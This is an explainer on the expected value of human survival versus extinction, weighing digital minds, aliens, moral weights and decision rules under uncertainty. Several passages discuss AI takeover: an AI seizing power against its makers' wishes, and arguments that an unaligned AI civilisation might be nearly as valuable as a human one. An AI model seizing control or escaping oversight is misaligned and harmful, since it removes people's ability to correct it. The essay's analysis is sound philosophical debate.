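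Consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If computers can be conscious, a sophisticated AI could be conscious whatever its goals were. It could enjoy achieving even a strange goal, just as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. Barnett adds that developers train AI systems largely on human data, so even an unaligned AI would probably share many human concepts of what is valuable.

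Few people hope to fill the universe with happy minds, and many would rather protect a wild habitat than cover it with data centres running such minds. When people breed animals, they usually do it to eat them. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. Whether the AI workers serving them were conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious workers were cheaper, as it would in an AI civilisation.

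Barnett concludes that alignment could plausibly be close to neutral on the total view. He still considers it clearly valuable for people alive today, who do not want to die.

Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, is less sympathetic to unaligned AI. He thinks comparing AI to corporations is just as accurate as comparing it to children, as people do when they expect to be happy with whatever their AI descendants choose. One can imagine an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and pursues something like profit. It might consist of conscious beings and still do nothing for their welfare or anyone else's.

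A commenter on Barnett's essay disagreed about where most of the value would come from. If welfare is mainly a by-product of work and consumption, human and AI civilisations may well produce similar amounts. But if most of it comes from value-optimised minds, a small difference in benevolence has a very large effect on total welfare. The earlier example of a civilisation with 1,000 units of resources had a total welfare of +701. If an AI civilisation spent a tenth as much on each kind of optimised mind, happy and suffering, and spent the rest on sentient tools, its total would be about −20. Human control could therefore add a great deal of value even if few people are total utilitarians.

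The by-products could also be bad. Another commenter pointed out that AIs would probably spend far more time producing than consuming, and that fear and stress might be useful even to very intelligent workers. Human designers might feel some sympathy for such workers. People probably evolved empathy partly because they depended on one another, while an AI that controlled everything alone wouldn't depend on anyone. But factory farming suggests that human sympathy may not help much. DiGiovanni thinks, very tentatively, that unaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering by settling space than humans would.

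Benevolent people might also choose to give power to AIs they had designed to pursue what is good. Forethought argues that the future is likely to fall far short of its potential by default, so a handover would only have to lead to something better than that. One possible deal would keep nearby space under present human values and devote distant regions to producing as much value as possible. This is a reason for optimism about successors that people have chosen for their goals. An AI that seized power against its makers' wishes would not have been chosen in this way, although it might be benevolent anyway.

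### If others settle space instead

If a pandemic killed all humans, another species could evolve and develop technology while Earth remains habitable. Aliens might also settle the regions that people would have reached. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect human descendants to share more of our considered values than that species or aliens would, because those values probably depend partly on human culture and brains. This difference matters most to people who think human expansion into space would be bad.

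To see why, let −*B* be the value of human expansion, and let *p* be the chance that somebody else expands if humanity dies out. If their expansion would be *x* times as bad, then

V(extinction) = −*p* × *x* × *B*,

and the value of survival is

−*B* − (−*p* × *x* × *B*) = *B* × (*p* × *x* − 1).

Survival is therefore better than extinction if *p* × *x* > 1. DiGiovanni gives Brauner and Grosse-Holz's guess for *p* as 30%, so *x* would have to exceed about 3.3. If others would be only twice as bad, survival would still do harm, but 40% as much as in a universe that would otherwise stay empty.

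Optimists also have to adjust their estimates, either up or down. If human expansion is worth +100 and expansion by others would be worth +50, a 30% chance that others would expand in humanity's place lowers the value of survival to 85. If their expansion would be worth −50, the same chance raises it to 115.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that a non-human civilisation would have a worse ratio of value to disvalue than a human one, and that the sum of the two would be no larger. Suppose human expansion would produce 90 units of happiness and 110 of suffering, for a net −20, while another civilisation would produce 60 and 140, for a net −80. The second net value is 4 times the first, so *x* is 4. If the probability *p* that another civilisation arises after human extinction is 30%, then *p* × *x* is 1.2, and extinction has an expected value of −24, which is 4 units worse than survival.

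Now suppose human expansion would produce 50 units of happiness and 150 of suffering, for a net of −100. Under the same assumption, the worst possible rival would produce 200 units of suffering and no happiness, which is only twice as bad. With *p* at 0.3, no rival could make survival the better outcome. At this value of *p*, the argument can give mild pessimists a reason to favor survival, but not people who expect the human future to contain less than about 54% as much happiness as suffering.

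DiGiovanni doubts that *x* is large enough even for many people who think suffering matters most. Factory farming and genocide count against humanity's record of moral progress, and humans plan their aggression unusually often for primates. We also have only one technological species to learn from. Any later civilization would reach less of the universe, because a new species on Earth might need millions of years to develop space travel and aliens might need billions of years to reach our region. If they could settle only half as much space as humanity, *x* would have to be about 6.7 per unit of space.

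There is also reason to expect *x* to be high, because civilisations that value spreading life whatever its quality may expand further than those that first ask whether the new lives would be good. The less compassionate civilisations might then hold most settled space. But if aliens are already on their way, human expansion could lead to war with them, causing suffering that extinction would avoid.

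The chance that another species on Earth would replace us is hard to estimate. As far as we know, only humans have ever built up advanced technology over generations. One participant in the Existential Choices Debate thought that a culture capable of this would probably not evolve again. Humanity's own success is weak evidence about the odds, because any species able to consider the question must have succeeded, however unlikely that was.

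*The Convergent Path to the Stars* (Riché, 2025) starts from a mediocrity principle, which holds that we should expect humanity's descendants and an alien civilisation to produce similar value if we have no information that distinguishes them. Nobody knows how a species' traits affect what its descendants do in space, so humanity would have to be very unusual to justify a very different estimate. This gives an *x* close to 1.

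In related work that year, Riché estimated that other civilisations would eventually claim 84% of the resources that humanity would have used, or 64% on more cautious figures. If they produced 90% as much value from those resources as we would, they would replace about 76% (0.84 × 0.9) of the value lost to extinction. Survival would then be only about a quarter as good to an optimist, or as bad to a pessimist, as it would be in an otherwise empty universe. The pessimist would still consider survival bad because the replacement would be incomplete.

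The 84% figure assumes evidential decision theory, which treats a person's choice as evidence about what others in the same position will choose. In a large enough universe there may be exact copies of us who face the same decision, so on this theory we should choose as though we were choosing for all of them. Worlds with many civilisations contain more of these copies, so they get more weight. If we ignore the copies, the same models imply that other civilisations would recover at most 50% of the resources, or at most 1% on the cautious figures.

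Even if the 84% is right, an average over all civilisations leaves out the fact that people alive today can try to improve the human future but have almost no influence over what aliens do. Someone who expects those efforts to succeed has more reason to value human survival.

Aliens also affect the comparison between a pandemic and an AI takeover, because an expanding AI would occupy space that aliens could otherwise have used. Suppose the human future is worth +100, an AI civilisation +20 and an alien civilisation +80, and that aliens have a 50% chance of arriving. A pandemic that kills everyone then leaves an expected value of +40, a loss of 60. An AI takeover leaves +20, a loss of 80, so it is worse than the pandemic even though the AI civilisation is better than an empty universe. If aliens would mostly create suffering, keeping them out would count in the AI's favour.

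### Leaving the choice to later generations

If humanity survives, people can also decide later, with more knowledge, whether settling space would be good. They could stay on Earth if they concluded it would be bad. Extinction would remove this choice. The value of keeping it, which economists would call option value, counts in favour of survival.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this value is small. Future people would have to judge the question better than we can, care enough to act on the answer even at great economic cost, and coordinate well enough to stop any one group from leaving. Modest progress would not help unless they met all three conditions.

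Civilisations good enough to refrain from settling space would also have done the least harm if they had settled it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values for space settlement in four equally likely cases.

| Correct moral view | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | +100 |

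The average is −3.75. Good agents would refrain from settling in the case worth −10, which changes its value to 0 and raises the average to −1.25, so the option to refrain is worth 2.5. Indifferent agents have no reason to refrain, because they do not care about the harm. If they also refrained whenever settlement was bad, the average would be +25 and the option would be worth 28.75, more than eleven times as much.

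In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed a 90% interval of −0.9 to +0.9 for the value of the future and calculated an option value of 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, a guarantee that people would never settle space when doing so would be bad would be worth about 0.22. An option value of 0.07 can reverse the conclusion of someone who expects the future to be worth −0.05, but not of someone who expects −0.3.

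The option's value also depends on what we are unsure about. It is worth more if we don't know which moral view is correct but trust our descendants to find out and act on it, and nothing if our doubt is about whether they will care. DiGiovanni adds that people who changed their minds after settlement had begun might be unable to stop it, and that survival gives malicious or indifferent rulers a chance to take permanent control.

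A commenter on Barnett's essay used option value to defend alignment, arguing that if unaligned AIs turn out to be worthy successors, people with aligned AI can still hand the universe over to them later. Barnett replied that this favours human values arbitrarily, and that waiting is harmful because people alive now will die of old age in the meantime. The commenter is right that a later handover would remain possible, whereas people probably could not reverse a takeover. But as with space settlement, the option is valuable only if people would use it well.

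### Suffering that already exists elsewhere

The universe may already contain beings in need of help, such as animals on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also mention stranger possibilities, including that some form of sentience exists throughout physics. Like wild animals on Earth, these beings affect the value of human survival only if people would make their lives better or worse.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough estimate for someone who cares only about reducing suffering. They assumed a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings that matter, and that altruists would then devote a quarter of their resources to relieving existing suffering. The expected share is therefore 0.2 × 0.25, or 5% of altruistic spending. They also assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones. On these assumptions, for every 100 units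 of altruistic spending, about 5 would relieve suffering and 2.5 would create it, so survival would prevent twice as much suffering as it caused.

DiGiovanni accepts the other assumptions for the sake of argument but thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most. In that case, 10 units create suffering for every 5 that relieve it, so survival causes twice as much suffering as it prevents. The two effects are equal at 20 to 1. DiGiovanni expects the agents who spread furthest to value existence for its own sake, so they might try to help alien creatures by multiplying them. Brian Tomasik similarly thinks that even if future people came to care about sentience in matter, they would be more likely to make it livelier than to reduce its suffering.

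Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their factor of two an upper bound, because altruists might run out of existing suffering to relieve. The estimate also counts only suffering that people create on purpose, not the suffering of sentient tools. At a ratio of 40 to 1, the advantage of survival is only 2.5 units per 100 units of altruistic spending. If future agents spent 99 times as much on sentient tools as on altruism, that advantage would disappear once each unit spent on tools caused about 1/4,000 as much suffering as each unit spent on rescue relieved.

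## Deciding when the weights are uncertain

In the invented example with 1 unit of human life, 10 of animal life and 1,000 of digital life, the value of reducing extinction risk is different for each view about who counts and how digital minds will live.

| Who counts | Value of survival | Value of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | +0.5 | +0.005 |
| Humans, and animals at a weight of 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.004 |
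| Humans, and animals at a weight of 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.003 |
| Humans, animals at 0.8, and digital minds with good lives | +9.7 | +0.097 |
| Humans, animals at 0.8, and digital minds with bad lives | −10.3 | −0.103 |

Let *q* be the chance that digital minds have good lives. The expected value across the last two rows is 9.7*q* − 10.3(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* exceeds 51.5%. At an animal weight of 0.1, the threshold is 48%. The choice between these two animal weights therefore affects the sign only for someone whose estimate of *q* lies between 48% and 51.5%.

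The last two rows assume a 10% chance that digital minds are sentient. If the chance is 0.01%, digital minds add or subtract only 0.01. Survival is then worth about +0.4 at an animal weight of 0.1 and about −0.3 at 0.8, whether digital minds' lives are good or bad, so the sign again depends on the animal weight.

*Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a forum post, recommends drawing up a table with a row for each credible theory instead of multiplying by only the most favourable case. The table shows which disagreements matter, but someone who doesn't know which theory is right still needs a rule for combining the rows.

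### Why averages favour the group that might matter most

The usual rule is to multiply each possible weight by its probability and add up the results. One possible weight can be thousands of times higher than another, but none can be negative, so the highest weights often account for most of the average.

Suppose someone is 99% sure that an insect's weight is 0.0000012, the figure from neuron counts, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 0.073, the average from Fischer's book. The expected weight is then about 0.00073, roughly 600 times the neuron-count figure. In the earlier example with 10,000 insects per person, survival is worth +0.50 per person at the neuron-count weight but −0.23 at the expected weight.

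An average has to work this way to account for unlikely harms, which is also why people insure their houses against fire. But nobody has records of how often theories of moral weight turn out to be true, like the records insurers have of fires. If the person gave the higher weight a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, survival would be worth +0.43, so the sign depends on exactly how small a chance they give it.

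### The two-envelope problem

An average can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a digital mind is equally likely to count for a hundredth of a human or for 100 humans. Measured in humans, its expected weight is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 100 ≈ 50.

If we use a digital mind as the unit, a human is equally likely to count for 100 digital minds or a hundredth of one. A human's expected weight is then also about 50, so each seems to matter about 50 times as much as the other.

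When moral weights are uncertain, the choice of unit can change whether survival has positive or negative expected value. Suppose a future contains 1 unit of human life at +0.5 and 1 unit of digital life at −0.1, and each kind of life has an expected weight of 50 when measured in units of the other. The future is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.5 in human units, but 0.5 × 50 − 0.1 = +24.9 in digital units.

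The name comes from a puzzle in which you hold one of two envelopes and know that one contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold half as much as yours or twice as much, so switching seems to give you, on average, 1.25 times what you have. But by the same argument, you would then switch back. The calculation is wrong because "what you have" is the larger sum in the first case and the smaller sum in the second. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, switching gains $10 when you hold the smaller sum and loses $10 when you hold the larger, so there is no reason to switch.

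If digital minds might matter either more or less than humans, the unit we choose determines which possibility has the higher stakes. If we set the value of a human at 1 in both cases, more is at stake when digital minds matter more. If we instead set the value of a digital mind at 1, more is at stake when humans matter more. To choose a unit, we need a reason to think that one of these values really is the same in both cases.

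One proposal is to keep the human value fixed, because we know our own experiences directly. Discoveries about neurons would not change how much a pricked finger hurts. If scientists found that chickens feel far more than we had thought, we would conclude that the world contains more pain, and our own pain would matter as much as before. Rethink Priorities follows this approach by setting the human welfare range at 1 in all its models.

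This proposal suits two of the three factors in a moral weight, whether another being is sentient and how intensely it can feel, because both are facts about that being. The third factor, the status multiplier, is a moral question, so knowing how our own pain feels doesn't settle it. The proposal is also hard to apply to digital minds that might have desires but no feelings. If satisfying a human desire could matter either half or twice as much as a human pleasure, the two-envelope problem arises even among human values, and we don't know whether to hold the value of the desire or the pleasure fixed.

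Brian Tomasik makes a similar distinction between facts and values in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering. He imagines a choice between sparing one human or two elephants some pain. On one theory, every animal counts equally, so helping the elephants is worth 2 and helping the human is worth 1. On the other, moral weight is proportional to neuron count. Tomasik uses an old estimate that an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human, so helping the two elephants is worth ½ and helping the human is still worth 1. With equal credence in each theory, helping the elephants has an expected value of 1.25, compared with 1 for helping the human.

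That calculation is fine if the two theories are rival factual claims about how much elephants feel, but rival moral views have no common scale. Multiplying every value in the neuron theory by 1,000 does not change its recommendations, but it changes the averages to 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants. Tomasik therefore thinks we should not average over moral views at all, or should at least admit that the average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

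The choice between human and digital units matters less when there is far more of one kind of life than the other. If there is 10^20 times as much digital life as human life, digital minds far outweigh humans in either unit. Digital units also don't work if digital minds might count for nothing, because in that case a human would be worth infinitely many of them.

### Combining moral theories

Many doubts about the value of survival are moral, such as how much suffering counts or whether value has an upper limit. We can still maximise expected value, but only if we can put the moral theories on a common scale. We then multiply each theory's valuation of an outcome by the probability that the theory is right, and add the results.

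*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, shows how much the scale matters. One essay compares three theories. The first sets no limits on value, the second limits it in both directions, and the third limits how good a future can be but not how bad.

| Future | No limits | Limits in both directions | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
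| Pleasant but far from ideal | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A cautious policy has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the pleasant one and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the theories are equally likely and the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the cautious policy has an expected value of about +0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. Almost all of that difference comes from the third theory.

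If we rescale the theories so that the distance between the worst and best futures is the same on each, the ambitious policy now scores higher, 0.17 to 0.14. Whether to accept an extra 15 percentage points of extinction risk therefore depends only on the choice of scale.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find both scales implausible because they depend on how large the universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On these scales, that discovery would have cut the influence of the theory without limits by a factor of more than a billion. They suggest it is better to compare theories in pairs and look for values on which both agree, such as how bad a certain amount of suffering is. The most is then at stake under the theory without limits, which is also the theory on which enormous digital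 populations matter most. They call such comparisons very thorny and draw no firm conclusion from them.

In draft work, MacAskill estimates that someone uncertain between moral theories should count bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as heavily as good things. In the earlier example of a civilisation with 1,000 units of resources, the total turned negative at a factor of about 4.5, so survival would be bad in that case for most of this range. MacAskill is more hopeful about the actual future because he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones.

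### Giving each theory a limited say

Averaging can let a theory that seems almost certainly false determine the decision if its stakes are high enough. An alternative is to give each theory influence in proportion to its probability, however high its stakes. Tomasik prefers a version called a moral parliament, in which factions representing different moral views bargain and divide resources among their projects.

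Suppose the 10% in the first example is the probability that each digital mind matters morally as much as a human, and there is a 90% probability that digital minds don't matter at all. With good digital lives and an animal weight of 0.8, survival is worth −0.3 if digital minds don't matter and +99.7 if they do. The weighted average is +9.7, so the view held with 90% confidence has no effect on the decision.

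In a moral parliament, delegates for that view hold 90% of the seats and mildly oppose survival. The other delegates care far more about the outcome and would give up a great deal to secure survival. A likely bargain is that everyone supports reducing extinction risk and, in return, most of the remaining budget goes to animals.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, faced the two-envelope problem when dividing money between people and chickens. When it measured value in human lives, a 10% chance that a chicken matters at least 1% as much as a human was enough to move most of the money to chickens, but when it measured value in chicken lives, a 10% chance that chickens matter hardly at all was enough to move most of it to people. In 2018 it planned to divide its money into "buckets", each allocated according to a different worldview, and expected at least half to go to improving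 the long-term future.

Open Philanthropy also wanted to allow deals between the buckets. In one hypothetical case, a dollar improves 1,000 years of chicken life, while $500 improves one year of human life. If a chicken-year counts for 0.5% of a human-year, helping chickens is 2,500 times as cost-effective. A rare chance then arises to improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. That is 1,000 times better than the usual ways of helping people but still less than half as good as helping chickens. A funder relying on a single average would reject it. Open Philanthropy finds it intuitive to accept, because doing so achieves so much on the human-centred view and gives up only an ordinary opportunity on the animal-inclusive view.

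Limited influence avoids the choice of a common scale, but someone still has to decide how many theories there are and how large a share each one gets. Splitting one theory into two similar ones must not double its share. Extinction risk is also harder to divide than money. One bucket can fund help for chickens while another funds help for people, but if one funds work that lowers extinction risk and another funds work that raises it, the two efforts offset each other and the money is wasted.

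### Caution about bad outcomes

Expected value lets a chance of a good outcome cancel an equal chance of an equally bad one. Some people think it is rational to give more weight to the bad outcome. Mogensen considers a rule for doing this, risk-weighted expected value, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. For a gamble with two outcomes, it gives

worst value + *r*(*p*) × (best value − worst value),

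where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and the function *r* expresses how cautious someone is. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of the better outcome counts for only 25%.

With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and the last two rows of the table, certain survival is better than certain extinction only if −10.3 + 20*q*² is positive, which requires *q*, the chance of good digital lives, to exceed about 72%. Under ordinary expected value, the threshold is 51.5%.

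Real projects change the probability of survival only slightly, and under this rule the value of a slight change depends on how likely survival already is. Extinction now ranks between a bad future and a good one. If humanity already has an 80% chance of surviving, a small increase is good when *q* exceeds about 60%. As survival becomes almost certain, the threshold returns to 51.5%.

For someone who ignores digital minds, caution can also strengthen the case for survival. If only humans count, survival is worth +0.5 and extinction is the worst outcome. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is then worth about 0.008 under the cautious rule, compared with 0.005 in ordinary expected value. Caution has the opposite effect for someone who fears that digital minds will fare badly, making extinction look less bad.

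### When no single probability seems right

All of these rules need a number for *q*, but the evidence about how digital minds will live may not support one. Some philosophers represent such beliefs with a range of probabilities, called imprecise credences. If *q* can be anything from 40% to 60%, the expected value of survival at an animal weight of 0.8 ranges from −2.3 to +1.7. On a common version of this approach, one option is better only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. Neither survival nor extinction meets this condition, so the sign of the expected value of survival is indeterminate.

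This differs from a tie. If *q* were exactly 51.5%, any small extra benefit of survival would make the expected value positive. With the range, adding a benefit of 0.1 gives −2.2 to +1.8, so the sign is still indeterminate. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends suspending judgment in such cases, using the example of someone who, after long thought, can't say whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower existential risk, and who finds any best guess arbitrary.

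Estimates of the value of survival depend heavily on what Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, calls judgment calls. Two experts could know all the arguments about future suffering, benevolence and aliens and still disagree, because they weigh them differently and can give no further reason for their weights. Buhler asks whether the judgments that favour survival are trustworthy. One reason for doubt is that natural selection never favoured the ability to judge the distant future correctly. The same doubt applies to pessimists' judgments, so it supports uncertainty about whether survival is good more than it supports pessimism.

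A further difficulty is unawareness. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that many relevant futures have never occurred to us, so we can't assign them probabilities. Even the futures we can describe, such as "humanity settles space", each cover a vast number of very different histories. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, concludes that we have no justification for preferring one action to another based on their total consequences.

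*I can't conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns 'cancel out'* argues against assuming that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because this treats ignorance as if it were a 50% probability. Its example is whether aliens would use our part of the universe better than we would. Having no idea whether they would is different from judging the two possibilities equally likely.

The main reply, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls the "sceptical response", is to keep listing the effects, putting numbers on them and choosing the action with the best total. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) reports that Greaves allows this may be correct in the end, while Mogensen has called it naive. A precise estimate can still be fragile, meaning that new evidence would easily change it. Someone who sets *q* at 53% today but expects to revise it by 20 points within a year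 has a reason to favour survival now and a much stronger reason to look for more evidence.

Another reply is that even a small credence that ordinary good deeds have good long-term effects should tip the balance, but this works only if our other beliefs are precise and balanced. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a view is right and survival is worth +1, and a 90% chance that we are left with the range from −2.3 to +1.7. The combined range, −1.97 to +1.63, still includes zero. *Rule high stakes in, not out* contains an exchange in which a defender of imprecision makes this point in general terms.

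If the long-term value is indeterminate or close to zero, the case for preventing extinction depends more on the interests of people alive today. *Axiological Cluelessness* finds that under a strong form of ignorance about the future's net value, existential risk reduction is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. This is consistent with Lewis's 2018 estimate that saving a year of life for people alive today costs more through extinction-risk reduction than through the best health charities.

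But health charities have long-term effects too. If indeterminacy about those effects prevents any judgment, it is also unclear whether distributing malaria nets is better than granting wishes to sick children. Anyone who sets long-term effects aside when evaluating malaria nets must explain why such effects should still count against preventing a pandemic. Imprecision is therefore a general problem for people who want to do the most good.

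### Improving the future that survives

People who disagree about whether survival is good may still agree on how to make it better. In the first example, with an animal weight of 0.8 and a 55% chance of good digital lives, survival is worth +0.7. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising it by one percentage point gains 0.007. Raising the chance of good digital lives from 55% to 56% gains 0.8 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.16, about 23 times as much.

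If the chance of good digital lives is only 50%, survival is worth −0.3, and making survival more likely does harm. Improving digital lives by the same amount still gains 0.16. The size of this gain depends on how much digital minds count, but it is positive whether or not the future is good overall.

MacAskill makes a more general case with the earlier model, which multiplies the chance of surviving, *S*, by the quality of the surviving future, *F*. With *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, eliminating all the risk gains only 2% of the best feasible value, but raising the quality to 100% would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Even raising it from 10% to 12.5% would match the complete elimination of the risk. In general, the ratio between the two possible gains is

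*S*(1 − *F*) / [(1 − *S*)*F*].

The ratio rises to 361 if *S* is 95% and *F* is 5%, and to 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%. It falls to about 1.9 if *S* is 65% and *F* is 50%. These figures compare two problems that nobody can solve completely, so they measure the room for improvement rather than how much a given effort would achieve.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the treatment of digital beings as one of the main reasons *F* could be low. If people own digital minds as they own software today, those minds may have far worse lives than they could have had, even if they don't suffer. Shutting them down may amount to killing on an enormous scale, and owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work. Giving them too much power could also be a mistake, because digital minds with full voting rights could soon outnumber human voters and control society. That would lose almost everything of value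 on views that give special importance to human values.

Moral weights matter here too, because a society can set them too low or too high. It might neglect trillions of sentient digital minds by giving them no weight, or spend most of its resources on software that feels nothing by giving it a high weight. In either case, the society could be rich, peaceful and popular with its citizens, so the mistake might go unnoticed.

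MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell note that *F* could be negative in worlds rescued from extinction, even if it is positive on average. In the earlier example of a well-run world and a badly run one, suppose the badly run world has a quality of −5% instead of +1%. The average quality is still +7%. But a world that has just needed rescuing is 95% likely to be badly run, so its expected quality is 0.05 × 19% − 0.95 × 5%, or about −3.8%. Preventing extinction then does harm in expectation.

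### Whether anyone can improve it

The strongest objection to this programme is that nobody knows how to carry it out. Almost everyone wants to avoid dying in a pandemic, but few people care how their descendants will divide up distant galaxies. Some may oppose improvements that go against their interests, as people who profit from digital workers may not want to give them rights. One country can stockpile protective equipment on its own, while rules on digital minds or space would often need international agreement. Many of the decisions are also far off, and AI advisers may do the work better by then, so early efforts could prove irrelevant.

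MacAskill concedes that if the case fails, it probably fails here. He and Trammell estimate that improving the future is 10 to 100 times harder than increasing the chance of survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these factors roughly cancel. They put the difference in scale at a factor of around 100, but conclude only that the two kinds of work have similar priority, because they are so unsure what can be done.

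MacAskill and Trammell's best evidence for optimism is the history of work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics. About ten years earlier, both fields had few organisations to fund and few jobs, and they doubted that much could be done. Research and new institutions changed that. The example is encouraging but selective, because fields that never became tractable are easier to forget.

Birnbaum is more doubtful about digital minds. We lack reliable signs of consciousness in AI systems and know little about what would be good for them, so it is hard to tell whether a policy helps. Advanced AI may also make consciousness easier to understand later. Birnbaum reports an argument for early work from Mogensen, who suggests that factory farming persists largely because it became established before people thought seriously about it, and that they would probably reject it if it were proposed now.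 Rules for digital minds might similarly be easier to set before an industry depends on such minds.

Birnbaum estimates that probably fewer than 50 people work full-time on digital minds, compared with a few thousand researchers in AI safety. But the two fields depend on each other. A catastrophe could prevent any good digital future, and much of the enormous value people attribute to AI safety depends on future digital minds having lives that matter.

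In the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), several supporters of preventing extinction appealed to its tractability. Extinction is permanent, while the effects of other actions may fade or turn out differently than planned. It is also bad on many moral views, so preventing it can attract a broad coalition. One participant was uneasy about shaping the future in any other way, because visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today.

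On the other side, some participants thought the future was bad on its present course, so making survival more likely would only increase the harm. Others expected it to be good but thought few people were working to improve it. One argued from the view that creating happy beings has no value. On that view, the welfare of future beings still matters once they exist, and there may be an astronomical number of them if humanity survives, so improving their lives could outweigh saving the billions who would die in an extinction.

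The two options also overlap. Several participants pointed out that work on AI governance and alignment can both prevent a catastrophe and affect how well the survivors live. Someone who thinks conscious AI would survive almost any takeover would count most of that work as improving the future. People who agreed about which projects to fund could therefore vote on opposite sides.

### The case against raising extinction risk

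Authors who doubt the value of survival reject the inference that if survival is bad in expectation, raising extinction risk is good. In a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, DiGiovanni gives several reasons against trying to make extinction more likely, above all by violence. Such attempts would severely discredit the cause of reducing suffering, so they would backfire even for someone who thought extinction was good in principle. People with different values also have strong reasons to cooperate, and attempts to cause extinction could instead cause other global catastrophes. Moral uncertainty and common-sense rules of conduct also count against such attempts.

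Even if we ignore everyone's rights, the danger of causing other catastrophes is reason enough not to raise extinction risk deliberately. When survival is worth −0.3, raising extinction risk by one percentage point increases expected value by 0.003. Suppose the attempt also leaves the surviving society a little more violent and distrustful, which lowers the chance of good digital lives by 0.02 percentage points. With an 80% chance of survival, that reduces expected value by 0.8 × 0.0002 × 20, or 0.0032, which is more than the gain. Nobody could be confident of avoiding such a small side effect.

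Most moral views also forbid killing people for the sake of a better outcome. Mogensen treats the value of survival as only one consideration in deciding what to do. MacAskill notes that someone can hope for an outcome and still think it would be wrong to bring it about, especially by taking large risks on behalf of other people. So even if we were certain that the future would be bad, causing extinction could still be wrong.

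In the debate, one participant asked why someone who expected a bad future did not work to increase extinction risk. The person replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. The first participant answered that a pessimist could openly argue against spending money on extinction-risk reduction without breaking those rules. Someone who finds the sign of the work's expected value indeterminate cannot make that argument, because on that view opposing the work has no better expected consequences than supporting it.

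DiGiovanni suspects that people with different moral outlooks could agree on projects they all prefer to either raising or lowering extinction risk, such as preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. Optimists and pessimists about digital minds would both support that work because it would improve the future whether the future is good or bad overall.
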